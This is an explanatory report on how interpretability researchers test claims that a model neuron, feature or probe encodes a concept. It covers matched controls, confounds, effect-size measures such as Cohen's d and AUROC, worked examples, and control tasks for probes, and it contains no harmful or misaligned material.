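# Controls and effect sizes in claims that a model component encodes a concept

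## What it means to say that part of a model encodes a concept

A language model is a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and predicts what text comes next. Training sets the values, often billions of them, that govern the transformations. Nobody chooses what the intermediate numbers represent, and interpretability researchers try to find out. Many of their findings take the form "this part of the model encodes that concept", where the concept could be a color, fear, or deception. The evidence is usually that the part gives higher numbers on text with the concept than on text without it. The strength of such a finding depends on which texts were compared, how the difference was measured, and what the researchers mean by "encodes".

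### Neurons, directions, features and probes

Given the sentence "The front door of the house is green," a model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it then computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The list has 768 numbers in the small model BERT and several thousand in many larger models. Suppose a researcher wants to know where in these activations the model stores the fact that the door is green.

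The simplest place to look is a single neuron, which is one position in the list. The researcher checks whether the number there is high at "green" and near zero elsewhere. Few neurons are this selective. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023), published in Anthropic's online Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a neuron that responds to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

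A direction is a set of weights, one for each neuron. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products gives a single score, called the projection. For example, three neurons with activations of 2, 0 and 1 and weights of 0.5, −1 and 2 would give a score of 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

Researchers can also use a second network to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands or even a million. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, and its activation is the amount of that direction in the sum. A feature's activation is zero on most text, and the feature "fires" when its activation rises above zero. Features have no labels at first, so a person or another language model looks at text that makes the feature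 fire and writes one, such as "the color green".

To build a probe, a researcher starts with a concept, such as green. They collect sentences that do and do not describe something green, then train a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups using only the model's activations. The classifier is usually a linear probe, which is a direction plus a cutoff. Neurons, directions, features and probes all yield a number for a given input, and this report calls any of them a "component".

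### Four claims behind one word

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), sets a demanding standard. In its example, a neuron corresponds to "blue" if its activation is large whenever the word appears and close to zero otherwise, and if changing that activation pushes the model's output toward or away from blue things. Claims that a component "encodes" something often cover only part of this standard, and the word is used for at least four different claims.

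The weakest claim is that the component responds to the concept. To show this, the component must score higher on a set of concept inputs, such as sentences that call something green, than on a set of control inputs without the concept. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, and its examples show how little this weakest claim implies. On the loosest usage, a person's heart rate represents their excitement because heart rate depends on excitement.

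A stronger claim is that the concept can be read from the component, meaning that the component's scores can be used to sort individual sentences correctly, including sentences that played no part in choosing the component or training the probe. Two sets of scores can have different averages and still overlap so much that it is hard to tell from a single score which kind of sentence produced it. Whether a probe can read the concept also depends on the format of the information. As Baker and colleagues note, the signals that leave the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but a simple linear readout cannot recover it until the brain has processed those signals further. A successful linear probe therefore shows that the information is in a form that later layers could easily use, but the information may still be present when a linear probe fails.

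Most readers probably take "encodes" to mean that the component responds to the concept and not to its lookalikes. A component that encodes the color green should not respond to blue doors, or to "green" when it describes an inexperienced manager. A correlation between the component's activity and the concept cannot establish this alone. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and Baker and colleagues observe that such a cell could equally represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a small piece of texture. A researcher needs inputs where one of these is present and the others are absent to tell which one the cell represents.

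None of this shows that the model uses the component. Testing that requires changing the component's activation and seeing whether the output changes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes from the company's interpretability team, describes a model that was asked for the color of grass. Two features (from a close relative of the sparse autoencoder) activated, both of which fire on "green" and have similar top examples. Turning down one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while turning down the other had no effect. But when the model was asked for the hex value of green, the code that web pages use for the color, turning down that second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. A claim that the model uses a component therefore applies to particular tasks, and a failed test on one prompt does not rule out use on others.

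In practice, some of the four claims can be true of a feature while others are false. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores a feature's label on four tests: whether new text written from the label activates the feature, whether natural text with the concept activates it more than text without, whether its strongest activations occur only on the concept, and whether amplifying or reversing it makes the model produce more of the concept. One feature with the label "belt" actually responded to the expression "under someone's belt". It did well on natural text but badly on text written from the label, since most sentences about belts don't use the idiom. *FADE* also examined the features that did best on a popular single score, which measures how well another model can predict a feature's activations from its label. The top tenth by that score were barely better than average on the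 first two tests and worse than average on the third.

### What strongly activating examples leave out

The standard way to find out what a component responds to is to run a large body of text through the model, sort the text by the component's score, and read the top ten or twenty entries. Automated labeling does much the same, except that a language model reads the entries. This procedure shows some of what makes the component fire, but not what else would make it fire or how often the concept appears without the component firing.

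Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that interpreting a neuron from the sentences that activate it most can be misleading. They passed about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an early language model from Google, and read the top ten for a sample of neurons. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to detect song titles. Its top sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. On Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for the same neuron began with a date and reported an event. On novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Anyone who used only one dataset would have found a clear interpretation and had no reason to doubt it.

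Neuron 221 was typical. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether a set was a component's top ten or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets from neurons (80%), but in only 4 of 29 random sets. For directions with randomly chosen weights, the annotators found patterns in 27 of 33 sets (82%). A pattern in the top examples is therefore very weak evidence that a component has a meaning, because the top examples for a random direction usually show a pattern too.

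Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, and so supplies a different cluster of similar sentences. Unusual sentences add to the problem. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the top ten for 56 different neurons, although the illusion survived when the researchers removed such outliers. The study also found some evidence of stable meaning in BERT. For common words, the researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This held for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and word within any one dataset, and for 1.9% in all four datasets, which is small but well above chance. They advised testing every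 interpretation on several datasets.

Sparse autoencoders were partly a response to the untidiness of neurons, and their features look cleaner. The Transformer Circuits Thread article examined one feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is 98% where the feature is strongly active and 25% where it is barely active, and the top examples come only from the strongly active range. Looking there first is reasonable because strong activations have more effect on the model's output, and removing the feature did make the model worse at predicting Arabic text. In a sample of text, the feature also failed to fire on the Arabic prefix for "the", and a different feature fired there instead.

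A list of texts that activate a feature cannot show which similar texts fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. If a feature's activating examples all mention watermelons, for instance, they test whether it also fires on new sentences about watermelons. For each feature, they collected 15 snippets that activated it, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts, and recorded the share of the ten on which the feature fired. They did not give GPT-4.1-mini a label for the feature, so an inaccurate label could not affect the result.

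Tian and colleagues applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Among 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor sensitivity is thus uncommon, but the activating examples don't show which features have it. Human judges who did not know the source called 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, against 83% for other real examples, so the failures were not due to unsuitable texts. The researchers could test only features that fire fairly often and on short snippets, which excluded 79% of those in the million-feature dictionaries, so the rate for the rest is unknown. Mean sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 for a million features and 0.92 to 0.94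 for 65,000. One known cause is that a narrow feature, such as one for algebra, can fire in place of a broader one for mathematics.

Top examples are also a poor guide to whether the model uses a feature. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to pick the only one in each group that changed the model's answer. Using the top examples alone, it scored 0.457 on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5.

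### Control inputs and confounds

All of this depends on which control inputs the concept inputs are compared with. A confound is a property that varies along with the concept in the data and could explain the component's response by itself. The usual confounds are topic, particular words, length, format, the token's position in the text, the source of the data, and word frequency. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe for parts of speech can do well by picking up how common a word is. Data source is easy to overlook, but a linear classifier was able to tell from BERT's activations, with high accuracy, which of four datasets a sentence came from. If all the concept inputs come from one dataset and all the control inputs from another, a probe may have learned to recognize the dataset.

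A matched control is an input that resembles a concept input in everything relevant except the concept. Suppose a component scores 6 on "The front door of the house is green" and 0 on random text, such as a sentence about a committee meeting. These scores fit a component for green, but they fit one for colors, houses, or adjectives at the end of a sentence equally well, because the random text contains none of these. A matched control would be "The front door of the house is blue." If the score stays at 6, the component is not specific to green. If it drops to 0, that rules out colors in general, houses, and final adjectives, since the blue sentence has all of them. But a matched control rules out only explanations based on features the two inputs share. These sentences differ in the word "green" as well as the color, so the component could still be responding to the word. Separating the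 two would take a sentence that calls an inexperienced manager "green", or one that describes a door as "the color of grass".

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, built a controlled comparison around Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets and can convert mechanically between them. The study used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Each had a paraphrase and, as a control for meaning, an unrelated sentence in the same language and script, within three words of the same length. In Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, an English sentence shared up to 57% of its active features with a Russian paraphrase, compared with an average of 13% with an unrelated Russian sentence. Some features evidently follow meaning across languages.

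Karne then reversed the design, keeping the meaning fixed and changing the form. The test covered features that had fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content. In the deepest of four layers, these features failed to fire on 7.3% of reworded English sentences and 30.1% of Serbian ones. Selection may explain part of that difference, since the features had to fire on English and Russian, with no such requirement for Serbian. Selection cannot so easily explain the gap between the two alphabets. Features missed 25.6% of cases in Serbian Latin and 34.6% in Serbian Cyrillic, even though the words were the same and Russian is also written in Cyrillic. The features that failed this way had labels such as "Olympic athletes" and "political leaders", which do not mention an alphabet.

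## Measuring separation on image neurons whose function is known

The choice of control inputs determines which explanations a gap in scores can rule out. Researchers must also measure the size of the gap, and common measures can give very different results for the same component. Knowing which result to trust is hard because nobody knows the true function of most components. If a hidden neuron scores badly as a detector of submarines, the label "submarine" may be wrong, or the measure may be bad.

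Image classifiers can be used to check whether a measure of separation works. A classifier has one output neuron for each category, and training pushes the "coffee mug" neuron's activation to be high on photos of coffee mugs and low on everything else. A sound measure should give this neuron a high score for the label "coffee mug" and a low score for a label picked at random. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer et al., 2024) ran this check on two measures of separation.

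### How CoSy scores a label

CoSy (Concept Synthesis) tests the text labels that other methods assign to neurons in image models. A label can be any phrase, so there is often no collection of photos to test it on. Kopf and colleagues therefore create the concept inputs by giving an image generator a prompt, such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label, and generating 50 images. The control inputs are photos from the dataset's validation set, which covers all of the network's categories. Many neurons produce a separate activation for each region of an image, so they average these to get one number per image.

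The next step is to compare the two sets of numbers. The first measure is AUROC, the probability that a random concept input scores above a random control input. It is 0.5 for a neuron that cannot tell the sets apart and 1 for a neuron that separates them perfectly. The second is the mean activation difference. This is the average activation on the generated images minus the average on the control photos, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. (The standard deviation, or spread, is roughly how far scores typically lie from their average.)

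A network might respond oddly to generated images, so Kopf and colleagues first compared responses to generated images and to real photos of the same categories. Across 50 categories in each of four classifiers, the output neurons responded slightly more to the generated images, but the difference was small compared with its variation between categories.

They then scored 50 output neurons with their true labels and with random ones. In ResNet18, a classifier with 18 layers, the average AUROC was 0.98 for true labels and 0.47 for random ones. The average mean activation difference was 6.46 for true labels and −0.11 for random ones. The other three classifiers gave similar results, with AUROCs of 0.99 for true labels and 0.44 to 0.49 for random ones. The control photos included some from the neuron's own category, but removing them barely changed the ResNet18 results. The average AUROC was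 then 0.98 for true labels and 0.52 for random ones, and the average difference was 6.59 for true labels and 0.08 for random ones.

Both measures therefore separate right labels from wildly wrong ones on average, but individual scores are less reliable. The AUROCs for random labels in ResNet18 had a standard deviation of 0.21, so if they followed a bell curve, about one random label in six would score above 0.68. The spread is probably this wide because the 50 images for a label resemble one another. If a coffee mug neuron responds slightly more to teapots than to the average photo, for example, it will do so for most of the 50 teapots. An AUROC of 0.7 for a single neuron is weak evidence for its label unless wrong labels reliably score lower on that neuron. At least one of the 50 neurons must also have scored below 0.7 on its own category, because the AUROCs for true labels had a standard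 deviation of 0.09 and no AUROC can exceed 1. One possible cause is a category name with two meanings, such as "crane", for which the generator might draw the wrong thing.

After checking the measures, Kopf and colleagues applied them to hidden neurons, whose correct labels are unknown. They compared three labeling methods on 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of ResNet18. CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to a list of words using a model trained on images and captions, averaged an AUROC of 0.93. INVERT, which picks the category that the neuron separates best, also averaged 0.93. MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions, averaged 0.61. Some of MILAN's labels, such as "nothing" and "similar patterns", are hard for an image generator to draw, so its low score is partly due to a limitation of the test. INVERT has an advantage on AUROC because it chooses its labels to maximize AUROC.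 On the mean activation difference, CLIP-Dissect scored higher than INVERT, 3.85 to 3.23.

### Four ways to measure the same gap

Studies of language models more often report Cohen's d or a difference in firing rates. To compare these with CoSy's measures, let M₁ and s₁ be the mean and standard deviation of a component's scores on n₁ concept inputs, and let M₀, s₀ and n₀ be the same quantities for the control inputs.

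- Cohen's d = (M₁ − M₀) / s, where s = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)}
- CoSy's mean activation difference = (M₁ − M₀) / s₀
- AUROC = (number of pairs in which the concept input scores higher + half the number of tied pairs) / (n₁ × n₀)
- Separation score = share of concept inputs on which a feature fires − share of control inputs on which it fires

The s in Cohen's d is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spreads of the two sets and gives more weight to the larger set. A d of 1 means the two sets' averages are one pooled standard deviation apart.

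CoSy divides its difference by the control spread alone. This is Glass's Δ, which Lakens (2013) recommends in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* when the two spreads differ substantially. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, which covers methods for combining medical studies, also supports using it because treatments that share one control group then all get the same denominator. Candidate labels for one neuron likewise share a set of control photos, so the label with the highest average activation always scores highest.

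Kopf and colleagues also define AUROC slightly differently, counting only the pairs in which the concept input scores strictly higher, so a tie adds nothing to the score. This has little effect for output neurons, whose activations almost never tie, but a large effect for features that are zero on most inputs.

If the scores in both sets follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread, d determines the AUROC:

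AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The formula follows from the difference between a randomly drawn concept score and a randomly drawn control score. This difference has mean M₁ − M₀. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the two scores' variances, s² + s², so its standard deviation is s√2. The concept score is higher when the difference is above zero, which happens with probability Φ((M₁ − M₀)/(s√2)), or Φ(d/√2).

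Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive this formula and a more general one for unequal spreads, Φ((M₁ − M₀)/√(s₁² + s₀²)). They tested the general formula on 9,298 patients hospitalized with heart attacks, using age to predict death within 30 days. The actual AUROC was 0.759. The general formula gave 0.760, and a version that assumes equal spreads and uses a regression coefficient gave 0.790. In their simulations with other distributions, the predictions were least accurate for the log-normal, which has a long tail of high values.

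Feature activations usually have such a tail and many zeros. In *Not normal*, Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026) simulated pairs of samples in which one could be lopsided or much more spread out than the other. Cohen's d remained an accurate estimate of the standardized gap between the means, but the probabilities they obtained by converting d were often badly biased. It is therefore safer to calculate AUROC directly from the scores, and to use the formula only as a rough guide when a paper reports d alone.

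### Three worked examples

Suppose a neuron's scores average 2 on concept inputs and 1 on control inputs, and both sets are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Then d = (2 − 1)/1 = 1, and the AUROC is Φ(0.71) = 0.76. A researcher could classify single inputs by putting a threshold halfway between the averages, at 1.5. This is half a standard deviation below the concept average, so Φ(0.5), or 69%, of concept inputs score above it. By symmetry, 69% of control inputs score below it, so the threshold classifies 69% of inputs correctly.

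Now suppose that only 1 input in 100 has the concept. Among 10,000 inputs, 100 have it, and about 69 of these score above 1.5. About 3,055 of the other 9,900 inputs (31%) also score above 1.5. The precision, meaning the share of flagged inputs that have the concept, is 69/(69 + 3,055), or about 2%. Raising the threshold to 4 improves the precision to about 15%, but only about 2 of the 100 concept inputs score above that threshold. With the threshold at the midpoint, d would have to be about 4.7 for half of the flagged inputs to have the concept.

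Neither d nor AUROC reflects this, because neither depends on how common the concept is. That makes them useful for comparing studies with different proportions of concept inputs, but it also means that a respectable d or AUROC from a balanced test set is weak evidence of how well a component would detect a rare concept.

The second example is a sparse autoencoder feature that fires at 5 on 20% of concept inputs and never fires on control inputs. Its mean is 1 on the concept inputs and 0 on the controls. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 5² = 4 for the concept scores and 0 for the control scores. With equally large sets, the pooled standard deviation is √((4 + 0)/2) = 1.41, so d is 1/1.41 = 0.71. The separation score is 0.20. The AUROC is 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60, because the concept input scores higher in 20% of pairs and the other 80% are ties at zero, which count half.

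CoSy's measures do not work for this feature. The mean activation difference is undefined because it divides by the control spread, which is zero. The AUROC formula counts ties as zero and yields 0.20, far below chance, even though the feature never fires on the wrong input. Converting d to AUROC also fails, since Φ(0.71/√2) is 0.69 instead of 0.60.

This feature has a lower d than the neuron in the first example, but its precision is 100% no matter how rare the concept is. The feature gives conclusive evidence about a few inputs and almost none about the rest, while the neuron gives weak evidence about every input. Whether the feature is better depends on whether a missed case or a false alarm is worse, which can't be determined from d.

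Cohen's d also depends on the relative sizes of the two sets when their spreads differ. If the researcher tests the same feature on 100 control inputs for every concept input, the pooled standard deviation falls to about 0.2, because most of the inputs are now controls, which have no spread, and d rises from 0.71 to about 5. *Meaningful Associations Redux*, a guide to effect sizes in research on child development, avoids this by averaging the two variances without weighting them by group size. A reported d is therefore hard to interpret without the group sizes and both standard deviations.

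In the third example, a researcher looking for a feature that encodes cooking finds one that detects the word "oven". The word appears in 60% of the cooking texts and 2% of a set of random texts, and the feature's activation is 5 when the word appears and 0 otherwise. The mean activations are 3 and 0.1, and the variances are 6 and 0.49. The pooled standard deviation is 1.80, so d is 2.9/1.80 = 1.61. The researcher then replaces the random texts with repair manuals and advertisements for used ovens, 60% of which contain the word. The feature now fires equally often on both sets, and d is 0. If only 30% of the new controls had contained the word, d would have been 0.63, so a loosely matched control set can leave a sizable gap unrelated to the concept.

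The table gives all four measures for the three examples, assuming the sets are the same size. For a feature that is either off or on at a fixed strength, AUROC equals 0.5 plus half the separation score.

| Component and controls | Cohen's d | CoSy's difference | AUROC | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron with normal scores | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | does not apply |
| Feature silent on all controls | 0.71 | undefined | 0.60 | 0.20 |
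| "Oven" feature, random texts | 1.61 | 4.14 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| "Oven" feature, controls with the word | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

### What counts as a large effect

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He meant these as rough conventions for behavioral research when nothing better was available. Lakens calls the values arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the same literature. Even in psychology the labels can mislead, because a d of 0.1 would matter a great deal if it described a reliable reduction in suicides.

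Related results suggest that the threshold for a "large" effect should be much higher than 0.8 for model components. True labels in CoSy had average differences of 6.46 to 13.12, depending on the classifier. If the scores for random labels in ResNet18 followed a bell curve, about one in eight would exceed 0.8. MILAN's labels for a network trained to recognize scenes averaged 1.11, with an AUROC of only 0.65. CoSy's difference is not quite Cohen's d, but the two are close when the control set is much larger than the set it is compared with, because most of the pooled spread then comes from the controls.

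Sparse features reach Cohen's thresholds easily for another reason. If a feature never fires on control inputs and fires at a fixed strength on a share p of concept inputs, then d = √(2p/(1 − p)) for equally large sets, regardless of the strength. Such a feature has a "medium" effect if it fires on 11% of concept inputs and a "large" one at 24%, even though it still misses about three quarters of them. Researchers who rank thousands of features by d and report the one with the highest d will also tend to overestimate its effect size.

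The control inputs affect d through their spread as well as their average. In the first example, suppose the researcher writes all the control inputs from one template, so that their average is still 1 but their spread is 0.2 instead of 1. The raw gap stays the same, but Cohen's d rises from 1 to 1.39, CoSy's difference from 1 to 5, and AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84. If the concept inputs also came from one template and had a spread of 0.2, d would be 5 too. The component does separate these sets better, but the result is weak evidence of how well it would separate more varied text.

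*Standardized or simple effect size*, a paper on what psychologists should report, describes the same problem in an experiment on how much people slow down when responding to a sound they have just ignored. Older adults slowed by 86 milliseconds and younger adults by 53, but the older group's responses varied more, so their d was smaller, at 0.58 against 0.83. The paper recommends raw differences with confidence intervals for most purposes. Raw activations are harder to interpret than milliseconds because their scale varies between features and between models. Still, reporting the two means and standard deviations next to d would let readers see whether a large d comes from a wide gap between the means or a narrow spread.

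Scores that bunch up at the end of a scale have the same effect. *Under my umbrella* (Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz, 2025) gives a formula for the largest possible standard deviation at each average on a rating scale. On a scale from 0 to 6, the formula implies that a difference of half a point between averages of 3 and 3.5 can have a d as low as 0.17. Between 5.5 and 6, the same difference has a d of at least 0.43, because everyone in the higher group must have answered 6. Feature activations cannot go below zero, and controls on which a feature never fires are all at zero.

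Papers often report effect sizes alongside p-values and confidence intervals. An effect size describes how far apart the scores lie. A p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least this large by chance if the concept made no difference in the wider population of inputs. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the gap in that population. Lakens shows that t, the statistic behind the usual significance test, equals d/√(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), so it grows with the number of inputs even when d stays the same. With 10,000 inputs in each set, a d of 0.05 gives a p-value of about 0.0004, so the gap is almost certainly real, but the AUROC is only 0.51, which makes the gap almost useless for telling inputs apart. With 10 inputs in each set, a d of 0.8 gives a p-value of about 0.09 and a confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 1.7, so the gap could be large or absent.

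Because of sampling error, a feature that fires on none of the 300 control inputs could still have a true firing rate of about 1% on such inputs. If the concept is present in 1 input out of 100, that rate would reduce the precision of the feature in the second example from 100% to 17%.

None of these statistics can detect a confound. With 100 cooking texts and 100 random texts, the "oven" feature has a t of 11.4, an extremely small p-value and a confidence interval for d from roughly 1.3 to 1.9. More texts from the same two sources would narrow the interval around the same misleading value.

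### Sanity checks for the measures

A random label is easy to reject, but in practice a label is more likely to be nearly right, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats, or "animal" for one that responds only to dogs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether 18 measures can detect these errors.

Oikarinen and colleagues start with a neuron and a correct set of marks showing which inputs contain its concept. They use real neurons from image and language models, and simulated neurons that match their concepts perfectly. In the missing labels test, they remove about half of the marks at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they mark random additional inputs until the number of marks has about doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad. A measure's score should fall in both tests. The measure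 passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in every version of the tests.

Five measures passed:

- correlation between the activations and the marks;
- cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but does not subtract the averages first;
- the F1-score, which combines precision with the share of concept inputs on which the neuron fires;
- intersection over union, the number of inputs with both the concept and a firing neuron divided by the number with either;
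- the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes the trade-off between precision and the share of cases caught across all thresholds.

Both of CoSy's measures failed the missing labels test, although Oikarinen and colleagues tested the mean difference without dividing by the control spread. AUROC fell for only 53% of the real neurons and the mean difference for 60%. Both did well on the extra labels test, at over 99%. (The paper calls this form of AUROC "inverse AUC". What it calls plain "AUC" swaps the roles of neuron and concept, and fails the extra labels test instead.)

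The failures occur when concepts are rare. Suppose 100 images out of 100,000 show cats, and a neuron fires on exactly those 100. For the label "cat", the AUROC, the separation score and the F1-score are all 1. If the label is instead "black cat" and 50 of the cats are black, the other 50 become controls on which the neuron fires. They are only 50 of 99,950 controls, so the AUROC falls only to 0.99975 and the separation score to 0.9995. The F1-score falls to 0.67, because only half of the images on which the neuron fires show black cats. If cats appeared in 10% of the images, with half of them still black, the AUROC would fall to 0.97, which is easy to notice. The problem is especially relevant to sparse autoencoder features, which often fire on far less than 1% of inputs.

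The 18 measures did not include Cohen's d or anything called the separation score. But for a neuron that is either on or off, the separation score equals the raw mean difference, so it fails for the same reason.

Scoring a label by the share of a component's top examples that fit it has the opposite weakness. Top examples leave out inputs that do not activate the component, so a label that is too broad can get a perfect score. In the extra labels test, this score did not fall for any neuron. Many automated labeling studies score labels on a mixture of top examples and random inputs, but this does not solve the problem. Correlation passed when Oikarinen and colleagues drew inputs at random, but when they chose half of the inputs from those with the strongest activations, its score fell for only 60% of neurons in the extra labels test.

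Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that insensitivity to missing labels suits CoSy's design. Nobody checks CoSy's control photos for the concept, so the controls for "coffee mug" may include coffee mugs. A measure that reacted strongly to such photos would penalize a correct label. They object to relying on these measures alone. They suggest using generated images to measure how reliably the neuron fires on the concept, and ordinary labeled data to measure how much of its firing the concept explains.

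They also ran a stricter version of CoSy's check. For neurons with known functions, they scored every combination of neuron and candidate label and checked whether the correct combinations scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and the F1-score and intersection over union both 0.81. CoSy's form of AUROC averaged 0.76 and the raw mean difference 0.70. Neurons with larger activations get larger raw differences, which distorts comparisons between neurons, and dividing by the control spread might have helped. Most of these neurons were output neurons, and hidden neurons may behave differently.

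The measures that passed still need suitable data. The F1-score depends on how common the concept is, because precision does. In the first worked example, the F1-score at the midpoint threshold is 0.69 if half of the inputs have the concept and 0.04 if 1 in 100 does. A balanced test set removes the rarity that made the F1-score worth using.

Effect sizes also cannot make up for missing controls. In a balanced set of cooking texts and random texts, the "oven" feature has a correlation of 0.63 with cooking. Its correlation with the label "the word oven" would be 1 on the same texts, but researchers would find this only if they tested that label.

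## Probes that succeed on random labels and untrained networks

The controls so far have been inputs that lack the concept. Researchers can also keep the inputs and remove the content they hope to find, either by giving the inputs random labels or by replacing the trained network with an untrained one. If the method also scores well on this altered version, called a null model, a good score does not require the claimed content.

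### Random tags for every word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) turned this idea into a standard check for probes. Its main example was a probe for parts of speech in ELMo, a 2018 language model. The probe takes ELMo's activations for one word in a sentence and picks one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "past-tense verb". Such probes get about 97% of tags right, but this accuracy doesn't by itself show that ELMo encodes parts of speech, because most English words have the same tag nearly every time they appear. A probe could do well by identifying the word and looking up the tag it had in the training data, even if ELMo had learned no grammar.

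To measure how well a probe can do this, Hewitt and Liang built a control task. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 tags at random, keeping each tag about as common as before. "Dog" might become a past-tense verb and "ran" a preposition. A word keeps its random tag in every sentence, in the training text and the test text alike. They then trained a new probe of the same type on the same activations to predict the random tags. Grammar is no help with this task, so the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. (If every occurrence of a word had its own random tag, no probe could predict the tags of new text, and the test would reveal nothing.)

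A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. Hewitt and Liang also tried a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which lets it learn more complicated rules. It scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5.

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the linear probe's accuracy is much better evidence about ELMo. The probe with a hidden layer can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so it might have reached 97.3% on activations that identified only the word. The linear probe does 26 points worse on arbitrary tags than on the real ones, so something in the activations must make the real tags easier for it to learn. For instance, nouns may have activations similar to those of other nouns. Selectivity shows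 only how much a probe could have memorized, not how much it did memorize while learning the real tags. Even the linear probe could have memorized a lot, since it reached 71.2% on the arbitrary tags.

The errors suggest that the larger probe added rules of its own. It often tagged singular names ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units cut accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% but left accuracy on the real tags at 97.2%, so most of the extra capacity had helped only with memorizing.

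Selectivity also depends on how hard the random task is. A second experiment trained probes to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. The control assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. Three simple rules are easier to memorize than 45 tags, so this selectivity of −0.7 cannot be compared with the 4.5 for parts of speech.

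Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained network, which kept ELMo's trained word vectors but passed them through layers with random weights. A linear probe correctly predicted 96.3% of the real tags on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so by accuracy alone, learning from context seems to have added almost nothing. On the random tags, however, the probe scored about 76% on the untrained network and only 65% on the second layer. Words are harder to identify in the second layer, yet the probe predicts their real tags just as well there, so it probably relies on something other than the word's identity.

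### When two null models disagree

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports a case in which controls with random tags and random weights lead to opposite conclusions. The paper compares two ordinary probes on GPT-2 with a method that has no separate probe. This method trains a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the text, to make GPT-2 itself output the tag. The table shows percent accuracy on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

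| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Random copy, real tags | Random copy, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The prefix has the lowest selectivity of the three methods (19.8) on the trained model, which suggests that it memorizes the most. On the random copy, it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns almost nothing by itself.

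Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to the assumption that accuracy on random tags reflects the probe alone. If it did, this accuracy would have been the same for the random copy, but it fell by 67, 24 and 13 points. Accuracy on random tags therefore also depends on the activations, including how easy they make it to identify a word. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network made this easier than ELMo did, probably because it kept the trained word vectors. Li and colleagues randomized everything, so their untrained network is a quite different baseline.

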